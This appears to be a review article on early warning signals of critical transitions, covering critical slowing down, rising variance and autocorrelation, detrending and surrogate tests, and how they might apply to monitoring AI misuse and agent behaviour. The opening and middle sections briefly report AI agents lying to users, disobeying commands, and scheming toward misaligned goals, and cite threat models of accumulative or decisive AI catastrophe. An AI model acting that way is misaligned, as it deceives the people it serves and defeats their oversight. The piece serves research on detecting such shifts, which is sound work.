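# Early warning signals of critical transitions in AI incident, misuse and agent-behaviour data

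## Critical transitions and why they might matter for AI monitoring

A critical transition is an abrupt shift of a system from one state to another that happens when slowly changing conditions pass a threshold. Shallow lakes turn from clear to murky this way, and some researchers also count epileptic seizures, market crashes and past climate changes as critical transitions. An early warning signal is a statistical change in a time series, such as rising variance, that should in theory precede the shift. Ecologists and climate scientists have searched for such signals for about two decades. For AI, the practical question is whether a monitor with the right data could have detected that deepfake fraud or misbehaviour by AI agents was about to move to a lasting new level.

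A similar shift may already have happened in both AI misuse and agent behaviour. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model" after the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, had added 108 entries in three months. For agents, which are AI systems that take actions to carry out tasks, Common Dreams (2026) reported on a British study of users' complaints collected from the platform X. Lying to users and disobeying commands appeared nearly five times as often as in October 2025. Both reports are retrospective, and neither establishes whether the problem crossed a threshold or merely grew. Whether there was any warning to find depends on which of these happened.

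### State, threshold and hysteresis

A person in a canoe gradually leans further over the side. The *state* of this system is the tilt of the boat. At first the boat has an *equilibrium* near upright, a state it returns to after a small push, such as a wave. The *control parameter*, the slowly changing condition that moves the system towards trouble, is how far the person leans. The *threshold* is the lean at which the near-upright equilibrium stops existing. The boat then tips over and comes to rest in its other equilibrium, upside down.

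Marten Scheffer, a Dutch lake ecologist, uses a loaded canoe to introduce critical transitions in a 2009 book. A review of the book in American Scientist (2009) notes that it is hard to know in advance where the tipping point lies. ABC News' *Predicting tipping points before they occur* adds that getting back into an upright canoe takes much more work than falling out. Once the canoe has capsized, sitting up straight again does not right it. Researchers call this *hysteresis*, meaning that the system tips at one value of the control parameter and tips back only at another, often much further back.

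The usual diagram replaces the canoe with a ball in a landscape of valleys. The ball's position is the state, the bottom of each valley is a stable equilibrium, and the hill between two valleys is the border. As the control parameter changes, the valley that holds the ball becomes smaller and shallower until it disappears. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) uses "resilience" for the size of the valley, meaning the largest disturbance the system can take without ending up in the other valley. The ball may barely move before the shift, so someone who watches only its position would see little change. But as the valley's sides become less steep, the ball rolls back more slowly after a push. Most early warning signals are meant to detect this slower recovery, called *critical slowing down*.

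A shallow lake shows how feedback can maintain two stable states. Underwater plants keep the water clear, and clear water lets the plants grow. Fertiliser and sewage can run into such a lake for years with little visible effect, until the water clouds and the plants die for lack of light, leaving nothing to clear it. The plants return only when nutrients fall far below their level just before the collapse. Deeper lakes, as Scheffer and colleagues point out, may respond smoothly to the same pollution. Two stable states therefore require a strong feedback. In their simple lake model, the self-reinforcing process must at some point rise more steeply than the lake's ordinary nutrient losses can offset.

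A drawback of *potential landscape* pictures is that they look the same whatever the subject. *Potential Pitfalls in Visual Models of Tipping Points* (2024) warns that the meaning of the ball and the landscape has to be worked out afresh for each application. Ecologists have done this for lakes, but one can draw two valleys for deepfake fraud without knowing whether the stable states they represent exist.

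### Growth, spikes and steps

Most rising trends in AI data have more ordinary explanations than a critical transition. Reports of fraud may rise steadily because more people use the tools each month. In that case, the number of reports follows the level of use and there is no second stable state, so if use fell, reports would fall back along the same path.

A spike is different again, because the system returns to its earlier state. For example, a trick for getting past a chatbot's safeguards might spread on social media and increase misuse for a week, until the developer fixes the flaw. In this case there is only one valley, so the ball rolls back down after being pushed up the side.

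When a company releases a much more capable model, or a database opens a new reporting form, the count can jump to a higher level and stay there. On a chart, this can look exactly like a critical transition, even though the system was not losing stability beforehand. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, states that a fast, permanent change in outside conditions leaves no early warning signal. This limit is especially serious for AI because new capabilities tend to arrive on release dates.

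Some shifts between two real valleys also come with little warning. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, distinguish three ways a system can tip. In the case described so far, the control parameter crosses its threshold. In a *noise-induced transition*, a random disturbance throws the ball over the hill while the valley is still deep, and warnings are unlikely. In a *rate-induced transition*, conditions change faster than the system can follow, and Dakos and colleagues think a warning is possible. Real cases often mix these, because a modest shock is enough to tip the system once the valley has shrunk.

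Rising variance and autocorrelation can also precede a change that is steep but smooth and fully reversible. They are, at best, evidence that the system is becoming sensitive to small pushes. They don't show whether it would stay in its new state, which is probably the more important question for policy.

### What would shift in AI data

For misuse, the state might be the share of fraud attempts that use a cloned face or voice, and the control parameter the cost of making a convincing one. A falling cost alone produces growth. A critical transition also needs a feedback that reinforces the change, like the one involving the plants in the lake. For instance, profits might pay for better tools, sellers might offer ready-made kits, or gangs might copy each other's methods once enough of them have switched. The test would be whether fraudsters keep using deepfakes after a defence raises the cost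 back to its level just before the shift. If they stop, the rise was fast but wasn't a critical transition. A later roundup by the AI Incident Database (2026) still found the deepfake pattern and noted that the same scam template can work across borders with local changes. This is evidence of persistence and perhaps of copying, but it cannot show hysteresis unless the conditions that favoured the fraud have first reversed.

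Incident counts record the events that somebody noticed, reported and filed, but monitoring needs the rate of harmful events per unit of *exposure*, the amount of use over which they occur. The AI Incident Database (2026) listed incidents 1471 to 1618 in its roundup for May to July 2026, which makes 148 entries against 108 for the winter quarter. More harm would explain the rise, but so would more use, more press interest or more editors. Incidents may also be listed years after they happen, and the winter batch included one from 2020. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, runs an observatory that had recorded more than 1,600 loss-of-control incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye (2026). However, it includes an incident only if a user recognises it and reports it on X, and most of those users were software developers. A qualitative shift in incidents would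 mean that the rate per unit of use had settled at a new level. Reporting could just as easily tip, with each story prompting readers to post their own, while the agents behave as before.

For agent behaviour, the state could be the share of sessions in which an agent does something its user did not authorise. The slowly changing control parameter is harder to identify. A model with fixed weights has no slow internal drift, so the parameter would have to lie in its circumstances, such as the length of its tasks, the breadth of its permissions or the number of agents working together. Groups of agents are a more natural candidate for critical transitions, because each agent's output is another's input, which creates feedback. *Human Values Matter* (2026) studies simulated communities of language-model agents and measures *lag-1 autocorrelation*, the correlation between each value in a series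 and the one before it. It treats a value of 0.985 as a sign that a community is near tipping and 0.958 as a sign of more margin. The difference between these values measures distance to a threshold only if the simulated society has one.

The word "tipping" also has a separate, narrower meaning. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) use it for the point at which a single model's output turns from harmless to harmful, possibly within one response. Their claim concerns the inside of a model, and tipping of this kind would not by itself make the behaviour of deployed agents change abruptly from one month to the next. Studying such changes requires records from real use. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue for collecting these records because laboratory tests of scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals,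 elicit behaviour that may never occur outside the laboratory.

### From lakes to AI risk

In 2001, Scheffer and colleagues wrote that early warnings of catastrophic shifts were difficult to obtain. Their 2009 review in *Nature* made the search for such warnings popular. Their view had changed because, mathematically, systems that have nothing else in common slow down in the same way close to a threshold, so one might see the threshold coming without a good model of the system. They gathered examples from lakes, ancient climates, asthma, epilepsy and finance, and openly acknowledged false alarms and missed shifts. Dakos and colleagues later searched the literature from 2004 to early 2023 and retrieved 887 publications.

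Early warning signals are attractive for AI because they promise a warning without a model of the system, and no one has a good model of misuse. Two authors have applied the idea of thresholds to AI risk, both only in theory.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligent system causes one abrupt, overwhelming event. On the accumulative route, many lesser harms, including manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and lost jobs, weaken the resilience of economies and governments until a trigger causes an irrecoverable collapse. In the paper's example, set around 2040, a cyberattack on power grids across three continents leads to market crashes, unrest and war. In terms of the landscape, the valley shrinks for years and then a shock throws the ball out. If that is right, early warning signals could exist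 on the accumulative route, while the decisive route looks more like a large external shock.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that such a complex process would be impossible to track, and replies that the complexity is a reason to build monitoring that looks for early warning signals. The paper leaves open how to identify those signals and does not address the values of the thresholds, so there is nothing to plot yet. The terminology is also unsettled. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) associates critical thresholds with *decisive* failures, which follow a hidden build-up of vulnerability, and treats gradual accumulation as something different.

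Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, presents a small mathematical model. The state x could represent an AI system's degree of misalignment. As long as a control parameter α stays below a critical value α_c, x stays near zero and the loss Y is zero. Above α_c, the state jumps and the loss depends on the size of the jump. Because α fluctuates at random, there is always some chance of a crossing. A large loss requires a crossing, so its probability cannot exceed the probability that α reaches α_c.

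Perrier goes beyond this upper bound and argues that the two probabilities become practically equal for very large losses. The proof assumes that x tends to infinity just past the threshold. But in the paper's example, a fold (the standard form of a tipping point), x grows only as the square root of α − α_c. A very large loss then requires the control parameter α to be far beyond the threshold, which may be much less likely than just crossing it. The upper bound still holds and would be valuable to anyone who knew what α was, but Perrier leaves that open and lists computing power, data, "agenticness" and the strength of attacks as candidates. The model also does not describe change over time. It draws α at random, with no slow drift towards the threshold, so it gives no reason to expect variance or autocorrelation to rise in advance. The paper advises finding the control parameter, measuring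 it directly and keeping it well away from α_c.

### Three questions for any proposed warning

The beekeeping study *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to judge such ideas by separating three requirements that people tend to conflate.

*Dynamical plausibility* means that the system can undergo a type of transition that, in theory, is preceded by warning signals. Proverbio and colleagues object to the common habit of assuming that a shift is coming and then reading any upward trend as a sign of it. For AI misuse, plausibility would require an identified feedback and a condition that changes slowly compared with how fast offenders adapt. The second requirement may be harder to meet than the first because new models come out so often.

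*Detectability* depends on the data. Warning signs may exist in the system but be lost in a record that is too short, sparse, noisy or loosely tied to the quantity of interest. A monthly incident count yields only twelve points a year, and it measures reports rather than the incidents themselves.

*Predictive utility* is the most demanding test. A signal must provide specific and timely information about the coming shift, beyond what ordinary changes in the system's level already reveal, and it must appear less often in systems that don't shift. In the bee example, the signals passed the earlier tests in theory but failed this one. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in hives that later collapsed, but a fall in average temperature distinguished those hives from the survivors slightly better. For a fraud monitor, the variance of last year's reports would likewise have to predict more than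 last month's total does. The warning would also have to come early enough. Brian Walker, a resilience researcher, told ABC News in 2009 that by the time anyone detects the change, the system may well have crossed the threshold.

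## Why systems recover slowly near a tipping point

Critical slowing down follows from a short calculation, each step of which relies on an assumption that may fail for AI data. Physicists first observed the effect in magnets near the temperature at which magnetism disappears. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reports that Wissel brought it to ecology in 1984 by showing that a system's recovery time grows without limit as the system approaches a threshold.

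### Recovery, variance and memory

When a system is a small distance y from its equilibrium, the pull back towards equilibrium is roughly proportional to y, just as a spring pulls twice as hard at twice the stretch. The rate of change is then dy/dt = −ky, where k is the recovery rate, and a disturbance that starts at y₀ shrinks as y₀e^(−kt). A disturbance halves in 0.35 units of time when k = 2 and in 3.5 units when k = 0.2.

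Small random disturbances keep real systems from ever fully settling. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) notes that a system's response to this noise carries information about the stability of the underlying equilibrium. A monitor can therefore test the system without disturbing it.

Let s be the size of the noise, defined so that over a short time dt the pushes add s² dt to V, the variance of y. In the same time, the pull towards equilibrium multiplies y by 1 − k dt, which multiplies V by about 1 − 2k dt. The variance holds steady when the loss equals the gain, so 2kV dt = s² dt. This gives V = s²/(2k), so the variance doubles if the recovery rate k halves.

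When measurements are taken a time D apart, each value of y is e^(−kD) times the previous one, plus the effect of the pushes in between. Those pushes are independent of the previous value, so the correlation between successive measurements, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is e^(−kD). It is higher in a system that recovers slowly, because more of each disturbance remains at the next measurement.

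The noise s appears in the formula for variance but not in the one for autocorrelation. Larger random pushes therefore raise variance even when the system is as stable as before. A rise in both indicators is better evidence of slowing recovery than a rise in variance alone, though it can also mislead, as the discussion of coloured noise below shows.

### The valley that disappears

The simplest equation in which a stable equilibrium vanishes is dx/dt = a − x², where the control parameter a falls slowly. While a is positive, x has two equilibria, √a and −√a. The upper one is stable, like the valley in the landscape picture. Slightly above it, x² is larger than a, so x falls back, and slightly below it, x² is smaller than a, so x rises. The lower one is the hilltop, and if x drops below it, x falls faster and faster. As a shrinks, the valley and hilltop move together, and at a = 0 they meet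 and disappear. Mathematicians call this a *saddle-node* or *fold bifurcation*. A bifurcation is a qualitative change in behaviour at a particular value of a parameter.

Ritchie and Sieber (2016), in *Early-warning indicators in the dynamic regime*, study the same equation with the signs reversed. They restate the theorem that every system that loses an equilibrium in this way behaves like this equation close to the threshold, which is why the equation is important.

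Substituting x = √a + y into a − x² gives −2√a·y − y². For small y the y² term is negligible, which leaves dy/dt = −2√a·y, so the recovery rate is k = 2√a. With this k, the formulas for variance and autocorrelation give the following values.

| Control parameter a | Recovery rate k | Time to halve a disturbance | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.25 s² | 0.14 |
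| 0.25 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 s² | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.25 s² | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 s² | 0.82 |

Between the first row and the last, variance rises tenfold and autocorrelation rises from about 0.14 to 0.82. Most of the increase in variance comes late. When *a* is three quarters of the way to the threshold, variance has only doubled, which is easy to miss in the ordinary scatter of a short record.

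The autocorrelation also depends on how often one measures, so no particular level of it marks a threshold. With a measurement every ten units of time instead of every one, it would be practically zero at a = 1 and only 0.14 at a = 0.01. A monthly count could therefore miss a slowdown in a process that normally recovers in days but now takes about a week. *Human Values Matter* reports autocorrelations of 0.985 and 0.958 for simulated communities of agents. Under this simple model, measuring the community at 0.958 three times as often would by itself raise its value to 0.986.

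### What the calculation takes for granted

The derivation treats a as constant while the system recovers, which is reasonable only if conditions change slowly. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, state this as an ordering of timescales. The random pushes must be much faster than the recovery, and the recovery much faster than the approach to the threshold.

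As a system drifts towards a tipping point, its recovery time grows while the time left shrinks, so recovery always becomes too slow to keep up with the drift eventually. In one of Ritchie and Sieber's simulations, the control parameter a falls by 0.0075 per unit of time. At a = 0.25, the return time 1/k is 1 and there are 33 units left before the threshold. If the same drift continued to a = 0.01, the return time would be 5, with only 1.3 units left, and the variance would lag behind the value in the table. When Ritchie and Sieber increased the speed of the drift, variance and autocorrelation did stay below their theoretical values, which made the warning weaker.

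The disturbances must also be small, because the calculation dropped the term y². As a falls from 1 to 0.01, the distance from the valley floor to the hilltop falls from 2 to 0.2, and the height of the hill, (4/3)a^(3/2), falls by a factor of 1,000. With s = 0.1 and a = 0.01, the formula gives a typical deviation of 0.16, nearly the whole distance to the hilltop, so the system would almost certainly have tipped already. The full tenfold rise in variance is therefore visible only in a system with very little noise.

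A noisier system can shift before it reaches the threshold. Ritchie and Sieber lowered the control parameter from 1 to 0.25, stopping well short of the threshold, with noise of about s = 0.63. The system still had about an 80% chance of tipping. Variance and autocorrelation rose beforehand, and Ritchie and Sieber don't count this as a purely noise-induced transition, because the shallower valley made escape so likely. Someone monitoring such a system therefore has less lead time than the remaining distance to the threshold suggests.

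Two further assumptions are less obvious. The first is that stability declines smoothly, so that k passes through every value on its way to zero. The second is that the measured variable takes part in the slowing down, which is always true in a one-variable equation.

Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, examined what happens when such assumptions fail. They sorted the literature using a Venn diagram of abrupt shifts, bifurcations and critical slowing down. Nearly all the successful demonstrations involved all three, and the researchers had mostly picked systems already known or suspected to have a fold bifurcation. Boettiger and colleagues conclude that one has to establish the fold mechanism before using slowing down as a warning.

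### Abrupt shifts without slowing down

In a purely noise-induced transition, the control parameter doesn't move, so neither k nor the two indicators change. The average waiting time for such a transition grows exponentially with the height of the hill relative to the noise. In principle, one could therefore estimate how often these transitions happen, but not when the next one will come. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) describes them as "fundamentally unpredictable" and gives the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, abrupt warmings during the last ice age, as an example. The example is disputed. Boettiger and colleagues cite an analysis of 25 of these events that found no slowing down, and a later study that reached a different conclusion.

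Chance transitions can also produce convincing false warnings in hindsight. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) cites simulations by Boettiger and Hastings in which systems that tipped purely by chance gave false positives at an increased rate. This is probably a selection effect. A system that tips by chance must first move far from its stable state, and that excursion raises the variance and autocorrelation of the last stretch of data. Someone who collects only records that ended in a collapse will therefore keep finding such rises. The same bias affects anyone who picks out a past surge in AI-enabled fraud and looks for signs before it.

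In a rate-induced transition, the valley keeps its shape but moves. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues work this out for the fold equation in *Tipping points in open systems* (2011). Suppose the valley and its hilltop both travel at speed r, with the hilltop behind. In a frame moving with the valley, the ball's position u follows du/dt = (a − r) − u², which has an equilibrium only while r is smaller than a. At higher speeds the ball falls behind until the hilltop passes under it, even though the valley's steepness and its recovery rate, 2√a, never change.

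A slightly faster change can tip a system that would otherwise have kept up. In a simple model of the Earth's temperature, Ashwin and colleagues shifted the way ice reflects sunlight from one fixed setting to another. At a rate of 0.18 per year the temperature returned to equilibrium, and at 0.19 it ran away. In another model, peat soil is stable at any fixed temperature but releases a burst of carbon if warming is too fast. Similarly, a fraud team that can cope with any steady level of deepfakes, given time to adjust, might be overwhelmed if the level rises too quickly.

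Because stability never changes, Ashwin and colleagues saw no general reason to expect the usual indicators to work here. The exception was steady drift, which becomes an ordinary fold in the moving frame, with a − r in place of a. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, then added noise to a valley that speeds up and slows down again, with a top speed just below the critical one. Autocorrelation had barely started to rise when the valley was moving fastest, and variance rose later still. Tipping most often came about 1.5 time units after top speed, or three times the undisturbed system's return time. Both indicators therefore rose before the shift, but by then the forcing was already slowing down on its own.

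A sudden outside shock, such as the release of a more capable AI model, gives no warning of this kind. Boettiger and colleagues mention krill in the Pacific, whose apparent regime shifts may simply have followed El Niño. However, shocks and slow weakening are hard to tell apart. Some researchers think climate change had already brought ecosystems close to a critical point when the Chicxulub meteor struck. If so, early warning signals could have preceded the mass extinction even though they were unrelated to the meteor.

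In some systems, stability does not fade smoothly before a threshold. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model by Schreiber of a prey population that fluctuates chaotically. As predation approaches the level that wipes out the prey, variance falls while lag-1 autocorrelation rises. In a three-species model by Hastings and Wysham, a small increase in environmental variability eliminates the top predator, and the variance of the populations does not change beforehand. Chaotic models like these are standard in ecology, and nobody yet knows which kind of model suits a population of fraudsters.

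### Critical speeding up

In *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019) consider a valley that becomes narrower while keeping its depth. If the width shrinks by a factor of c, the sides get steeper and the recovery rate rises by a factor of c². Variance falls by the same factor, and autocorrelation also falls. These are signs of a system becoming more stable, yet the expected time to escape the valley falls by a factor of c². This happens because the distance to the edge shrinks in proportion to the size of the fluctuations, so each fluctuation is as likely as before to carry the system out, and fluctuations follow one another c² times as fast.

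One test of this used a simulated species that dies out if its numbers fall too low, while a competitor gradually takes its territory. Variance and autocorrelation dropped by more than half, so someone watching for the standard signs would have concluded that the species was getting safer, but by time 871 all 5,000 simulated populations had collapsed. In the equation used for the simulation, the valley also gets shallower as the territory shrinks, so narrowing alone did not cause the collapses.

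A fall in variance is no more reliable as a warning than a rise. If the valley deepens as it narrows, the system may be safer, as Titus and colleagues acknowledge. If it flattens as it narrows, the two effects can cancel and leave the indicators unchanged. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe a second way recovery can speed up, in systems that stick and then slip, and conclude that even the direction of the signal depends on the model. The indicators therefore do not replace a model of the system, because interpreting them requires knowing how the valley is changing.

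### Slowing down without an abrupt shift

Early warning signals can also appear before a change that is not catastrophic. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, using a classic model of grazed vegetation in which the most plant matter the land can support determines how the plants respond to heavier grazing. When this maximum is 10, the vegetation collapses abruptly and shows hysteresis. At 5.2 it declines steeply but without a jump, and at 2 it declines gradually.

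Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three versions, although less steeply in the gradual one. In that version, the recovery rate falls to a minimum above zero and then increases, so the indicators peak and then fall. While they are rising, they may be impossible to tell apart from the signs of a coming collapse. Kéfi and colleagues also found the same rise before a population declines smoothly to extinction and before steady populations of predators and prey start to cycle.

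On this evidence, the indicators can't identify the type of upcoming change. They can't predict its date either, because they rise gradually and can only be interpreted against a baseline. The level of the series may be a better guide to the type. It often changes too little to notice before a fold, whereas it visibly approaches zero as a population nears extinction, and damped oscillations tend to precede the onset of cycles.

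Kéfi and colleagues still see the indicators as useful general signs of declining stability, which seems fair for AI monitoring too. A team would want to know if misuse was responding more and more strongly to small events, even if the eventual change turned out to be reversible. It would have to weigh the drawbacks of acting without knowing what kind of change was coming, since a gradual increase may not justify the emergency measures that a collapse would.

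### Noise with a memory

The calculation assumed *white noise*, in which each push is unrelated to the last, but many real disturbances persist. A heatwave lasts for days, and a news story can affect incident reports for weeks. Researchers call such noise *coloured*, or *red* when slow fluctuations dominate it.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen work out the case in which the noise is autocorrelated, with a correlation that decays at rate β. The lag-1 autocorrelation becomes (k·e^(−βD) − β·e^(−kD))/(k − β), and the variance is proportional to 1/(kβ(k + β)). Both indicators still rise as k approaches zero. With β = 0.5 and the values of k from the table, autocorrelation rises from 0.76 to 0.96 instead of from 0.14 to 0.82, and variance rises about 36-fold instead of tenfold.

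Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen caution that the larger rise in variance may be harder to detect than the slower increase under white noise. When successive values are very similar, a record contains less independent information, so estimating anything from it requires a longer record.

Changes in the noise can also cause a false alarm. Suppose that k stays at 2, so stability does not change, but β falls from 0.5 to 0.1 because disturbances last longer. By the same formulas, autocorrelation rises from 0.76 to 0.95 and variance rises about sixfold, so both classic signs appear even though no threshold is near. In AI incident data, this could happen if the public stayed interested in stories about AI for longer. *Warning signs for non-Markovian bifurcations* (2021) also warns that people can misinterpret the signs if they ignore correlation in the noise.

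Extreme events cause a related problem, because the formula for variance holds only when pushes are reasonably regular in size. *Early warning signs of critical transitions* (2023) examines noise with such heavy tails that the variance never settles at a finite value. The measured variance can then drift upwards over a long record even when the control parameter is constant. This is a concern for financial losses from fraud, where a few cases may be far larger than all the others.

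### Signs outside the measured variable

A system with more than one variable can lose stability in one direction while gaining it in another. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed this with a model in which a predator eats only adult prey. They raised the predator's death rate step by step until the predator population suddenly collapsed. Neither the predators nor the adult prey gave any warning. Only the juvenile prey fluctuated more, because the direction in which the system recovers slowly near this threshold consists almost entirely of changes in juvenile numbers.

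Even that sign depended on where the noise entered. When random disturbances affected only the adults, or affected all three groups identically and at the same time, variation and autocorrelation gave no warning in any group. Boerlijst and colleagues used 50,000 units of simulated time at every step, so scarce data cannot explain the lack of warning. The model still had critical slowing down, but the disturbances did not push the system in the direction in which recovery was slow.

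*Which System Variables Carry Robust Early Signs of Upcoming Phase Transition?*, a reply to this study, argues that the study's method was too limited and that one needs to analyse the model's recovery rates in every direction. This may well recover the signal in a model whose equations are known, but it is less help to a monitor who has only a time series. For AI misuse, the equivalent of the juveniles might be small experiments by a few offenders, which are much less likely to reach a database than successful frauds.

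Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen describe a more general form of the problem. Suppose the measured quantity mixes the weakening variable with a second one that fluctuates steadily and has no connection with the threshold. The variances of the two parts add. As the threshold approaches, the weakening part eventually dominates, so the signs do appear unless the measurement misses the weakening direction completely. The second variable delays them, and the remaining question is by how much.

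For example, suppose that in the fold equation the weakening part contributes a variance of 1 at a = 1, and the steady background contributes 10. Total variance would then rise by half only when a had fallen to 0.024, rather than at 0.44 without the background. A monitor who waits for a 50% increase would lose nearly all of the lead time.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also study systems with inertia, which keep moving for a while after a push and so have velocity as an extra dimension. Autocorrelation in the system's position is always higher than without inertia and rises faster near the threshold, which can make slowing down easier to detect. But if friction is very strong, autocorrelation is already close to 1 far from the threshold and has hardly any room to rise. The system's velocity shows no slowing down in either case, so someone who tracked only the speed of change would miss it.

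They conclude that the absence of clear signals is not evidence that a system is far from a critical transition. It can also mislead someone who uses the indicators to estimate the remaining distance. In the example with the steady background, total variance rises from 11 to 20 as a falls from 1 to 0.01. An analyst who attributed all of that variance to the weakening part would calculate that a was still 0.30 when it was actually 0.01.

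## Turning a time series into a warning

The theory predicts how variance and autocorrelation change near a threshold, but someone monitoring a system usually has to estimate both from a single record. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) sets out the standard procedure and demonstrates it on simulated vegetation that collapses as grazing gradually increases. The analyst removes the trend, calculates indicators in a moving window, measures any rise in them, and compares it with what chance alone would produce. To issue a warning, the analyst also needs a cutoff for the indicators. The choices made at each step can create or remove a signal.

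### Removing the trend

Dakos and colleagues first cut the record off at time step 970, just before the collapse, because the jump would swamp any indicator. They then subtracted a smooth curve and kept the *residuals*, the fluctuations around it.

Failing to subtract the trend can create a false signal. Suppose monthly incident reports fluctuate at random with a standard deviation of 1, and their average grows by 1 a year. In a 24-month window, the growth alone raises the variance from 1 to about 1.33 and the lag-1 autocorrelation from 0 to about 0.2. If the growth rate then doubles, they rise to about 2.33 and 0.5. Accelerating use of an AI tool could therefore raise both measures, just as critical slowing down does. Counts also usually vary more as their average rises, and subtracting a trend does not correct for this.

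A curve that follows the data too closely absorbs the slow fluctuations that the indicators are meant to measure. When Dakos and colleagues used very narrow smoothing, the standard deviation sometimes fell as the collapse approached.

Filling gaps in the record by interpolation makes neighbouring values more alike, which artificially raises autocorrelation, as *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems* (2026) points out. The same paper shows that common ways of removing seasonal cycles can bias the estimated recovery rate. Leaving the gaps empty also causes problems. According to Liu, Morr and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators*, one missing value removes one observation from the variance but two from the autocorrelation, so the two indicators no longer describe the same data. They also found that outliers tend to lower the estimated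 autocorrelation, which makes a system look more resilient than it is.

### Choosing a window

The analyst calculates the indicators over a window of residuals, moves the window forward one step and repeats. Besides variance (or its square root, the standard deviation) and lag-1 autocorrelation, Dakos and colleagues calculated *skewness*, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. Near a threshold, a system spends more time on the side nearer the other state, so skewness may rise or fall depending on whether that state lies above or below the current one.

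Their window covered half the record, or 485 points. A long window gives steadier estimates but blurs together periods when the system's stability differed, while a short one follows changes faster but is noisier. *Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data reveals loss of Amazon rainforest resilience* (2023) reports that its indicators were less stable in three-year windows (36 monthly points) than in its usual five-year windows, although the main result held.

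Autocorrelation and variance estimates from short series are noisy. An autocorrelation estimated from n observations has a standard error of about √((1 − ρ²)/n), where ρ is the true value. With 24 observations and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, this is √(0.75/24), or about 0.18, so estimates from 0.15 to 0.85 would be unremarkable. In the earlier fold example, autocorrelation rose from 0.14 to 0.82 over nearly the whole approach to the threshold, so two years of monthly data could barely distinguish the start from the end. In the same window, the standard error of the variance estimate is about 37% of the true variance.

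To tell an autocorrelation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with reasonable confidence, an analyst would need two separate windows of about 126 observations each. With monthly data, each window would last more than ten years.

Measuring more often helps little once measurements are much closer together than the system's recovery time, 1/k. The relative error in both the recovery rate and the variance is then about √(2/(kT)), where T is the time the window covers. This error doesn't depend on the number of measurements, because closely spaced values mostly repeat each other. Reducing it to 10% takes a window of 200 recovery times, which is nearly four years for a process that recovers in a week.

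Proverbio and colleagues found this limit in simulated bee colonies. One year of data showed no lasting significant trend in variance or autocorrelation, even with ten samples a day. In a much longer simulation, the signals became detectable after about 1,600 days.

The formula also implies that estimates get worse as k falls, which is when accurate estimates matter most. Brock and Carpenter (2012) found the same pattern in *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, using a more flexible family of indicators that generally rose before a simulated transition but became very uncertain close to it.

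### Measuring the rise

The usual measure of the trend is Kendall's tau. Across all pairs of values in the indicator series, it is the share in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. Tau ranges from −1, when the indicator falls at every step, to 1, when it rises at every step. In the simulated vegetation, tau was 0.94 for autocorrelation and −0.48 for skewness.

Tau does not depend on the size of the rise. If autocorrelation increases at every step, tau is 1 whether it goes from 0.50 to 0.52 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

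Overlapping windows cause a more serious problem. In a ten-year monthly record, a five-year window has 61 possible positions, but neighbouring positions share 59 of their 60 months. One unusual month can stay in the window for five years and push dozens of successive values the same way. The textbook significance test for tau assumes 61 independent values, so it would count any tau above about 0.17 as significant. The record contains only two windows that don't overlap, and the second estimate will be higher than the first about half the time by chance.

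Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated a stable population in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* and found that its autocorrelation rose with a tau of 0.7, a trend that could be mistaken for a warning. When they simulated many stable records, tau spread over nearly its whole range rather than clustering around zero.

### Comparing with surrogates

Because the textbook test fails, Dakos and colleagues compared their record with *surrogates*, artificial series that resemble the data but come from a process whose stability does not change. They fitted a linear model to the residuals, used it to simulate 1,000 series of the same length, and calculated tau for each using the same overlapping windows. The surrogates therefore show how large a tau those windows can produce when stability does not change. The p-value is the share of surrogates with a trend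 at least as strong as the real one.

Autocorrelation passed this test with a p-value of at most 0.001. The evidence was weaker for standard deviation (p = 0.073) and skewness (p = 0.8), even though the record had 970 points and ended in a critical transition. A monthly record of that length would take 81 years to collect.

Badly made surrogates can make a trend look significant when it isn't. Shuffling the data at random destroys their natural autocorrelation, so the surrogates vary too little from window to window and the real trend looks exceptional by comparison. *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints* (Ben-Yami, Skiba and colleagues, 2023) identifies a subtler mistake, making surrogates of the indicator series instead of the original data. This ignores the full range of indicator curves that the same kind of data could have produced, so it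 overstates significance. The paper also recommends giving the surrogates the same gaps and gap-filling as the real record.

Even when the test is sound, a significant trend rules out only the particular unchanging process used to generate the surrogates. The trend may still come from a change in the disturbances rather than an approaching transition.

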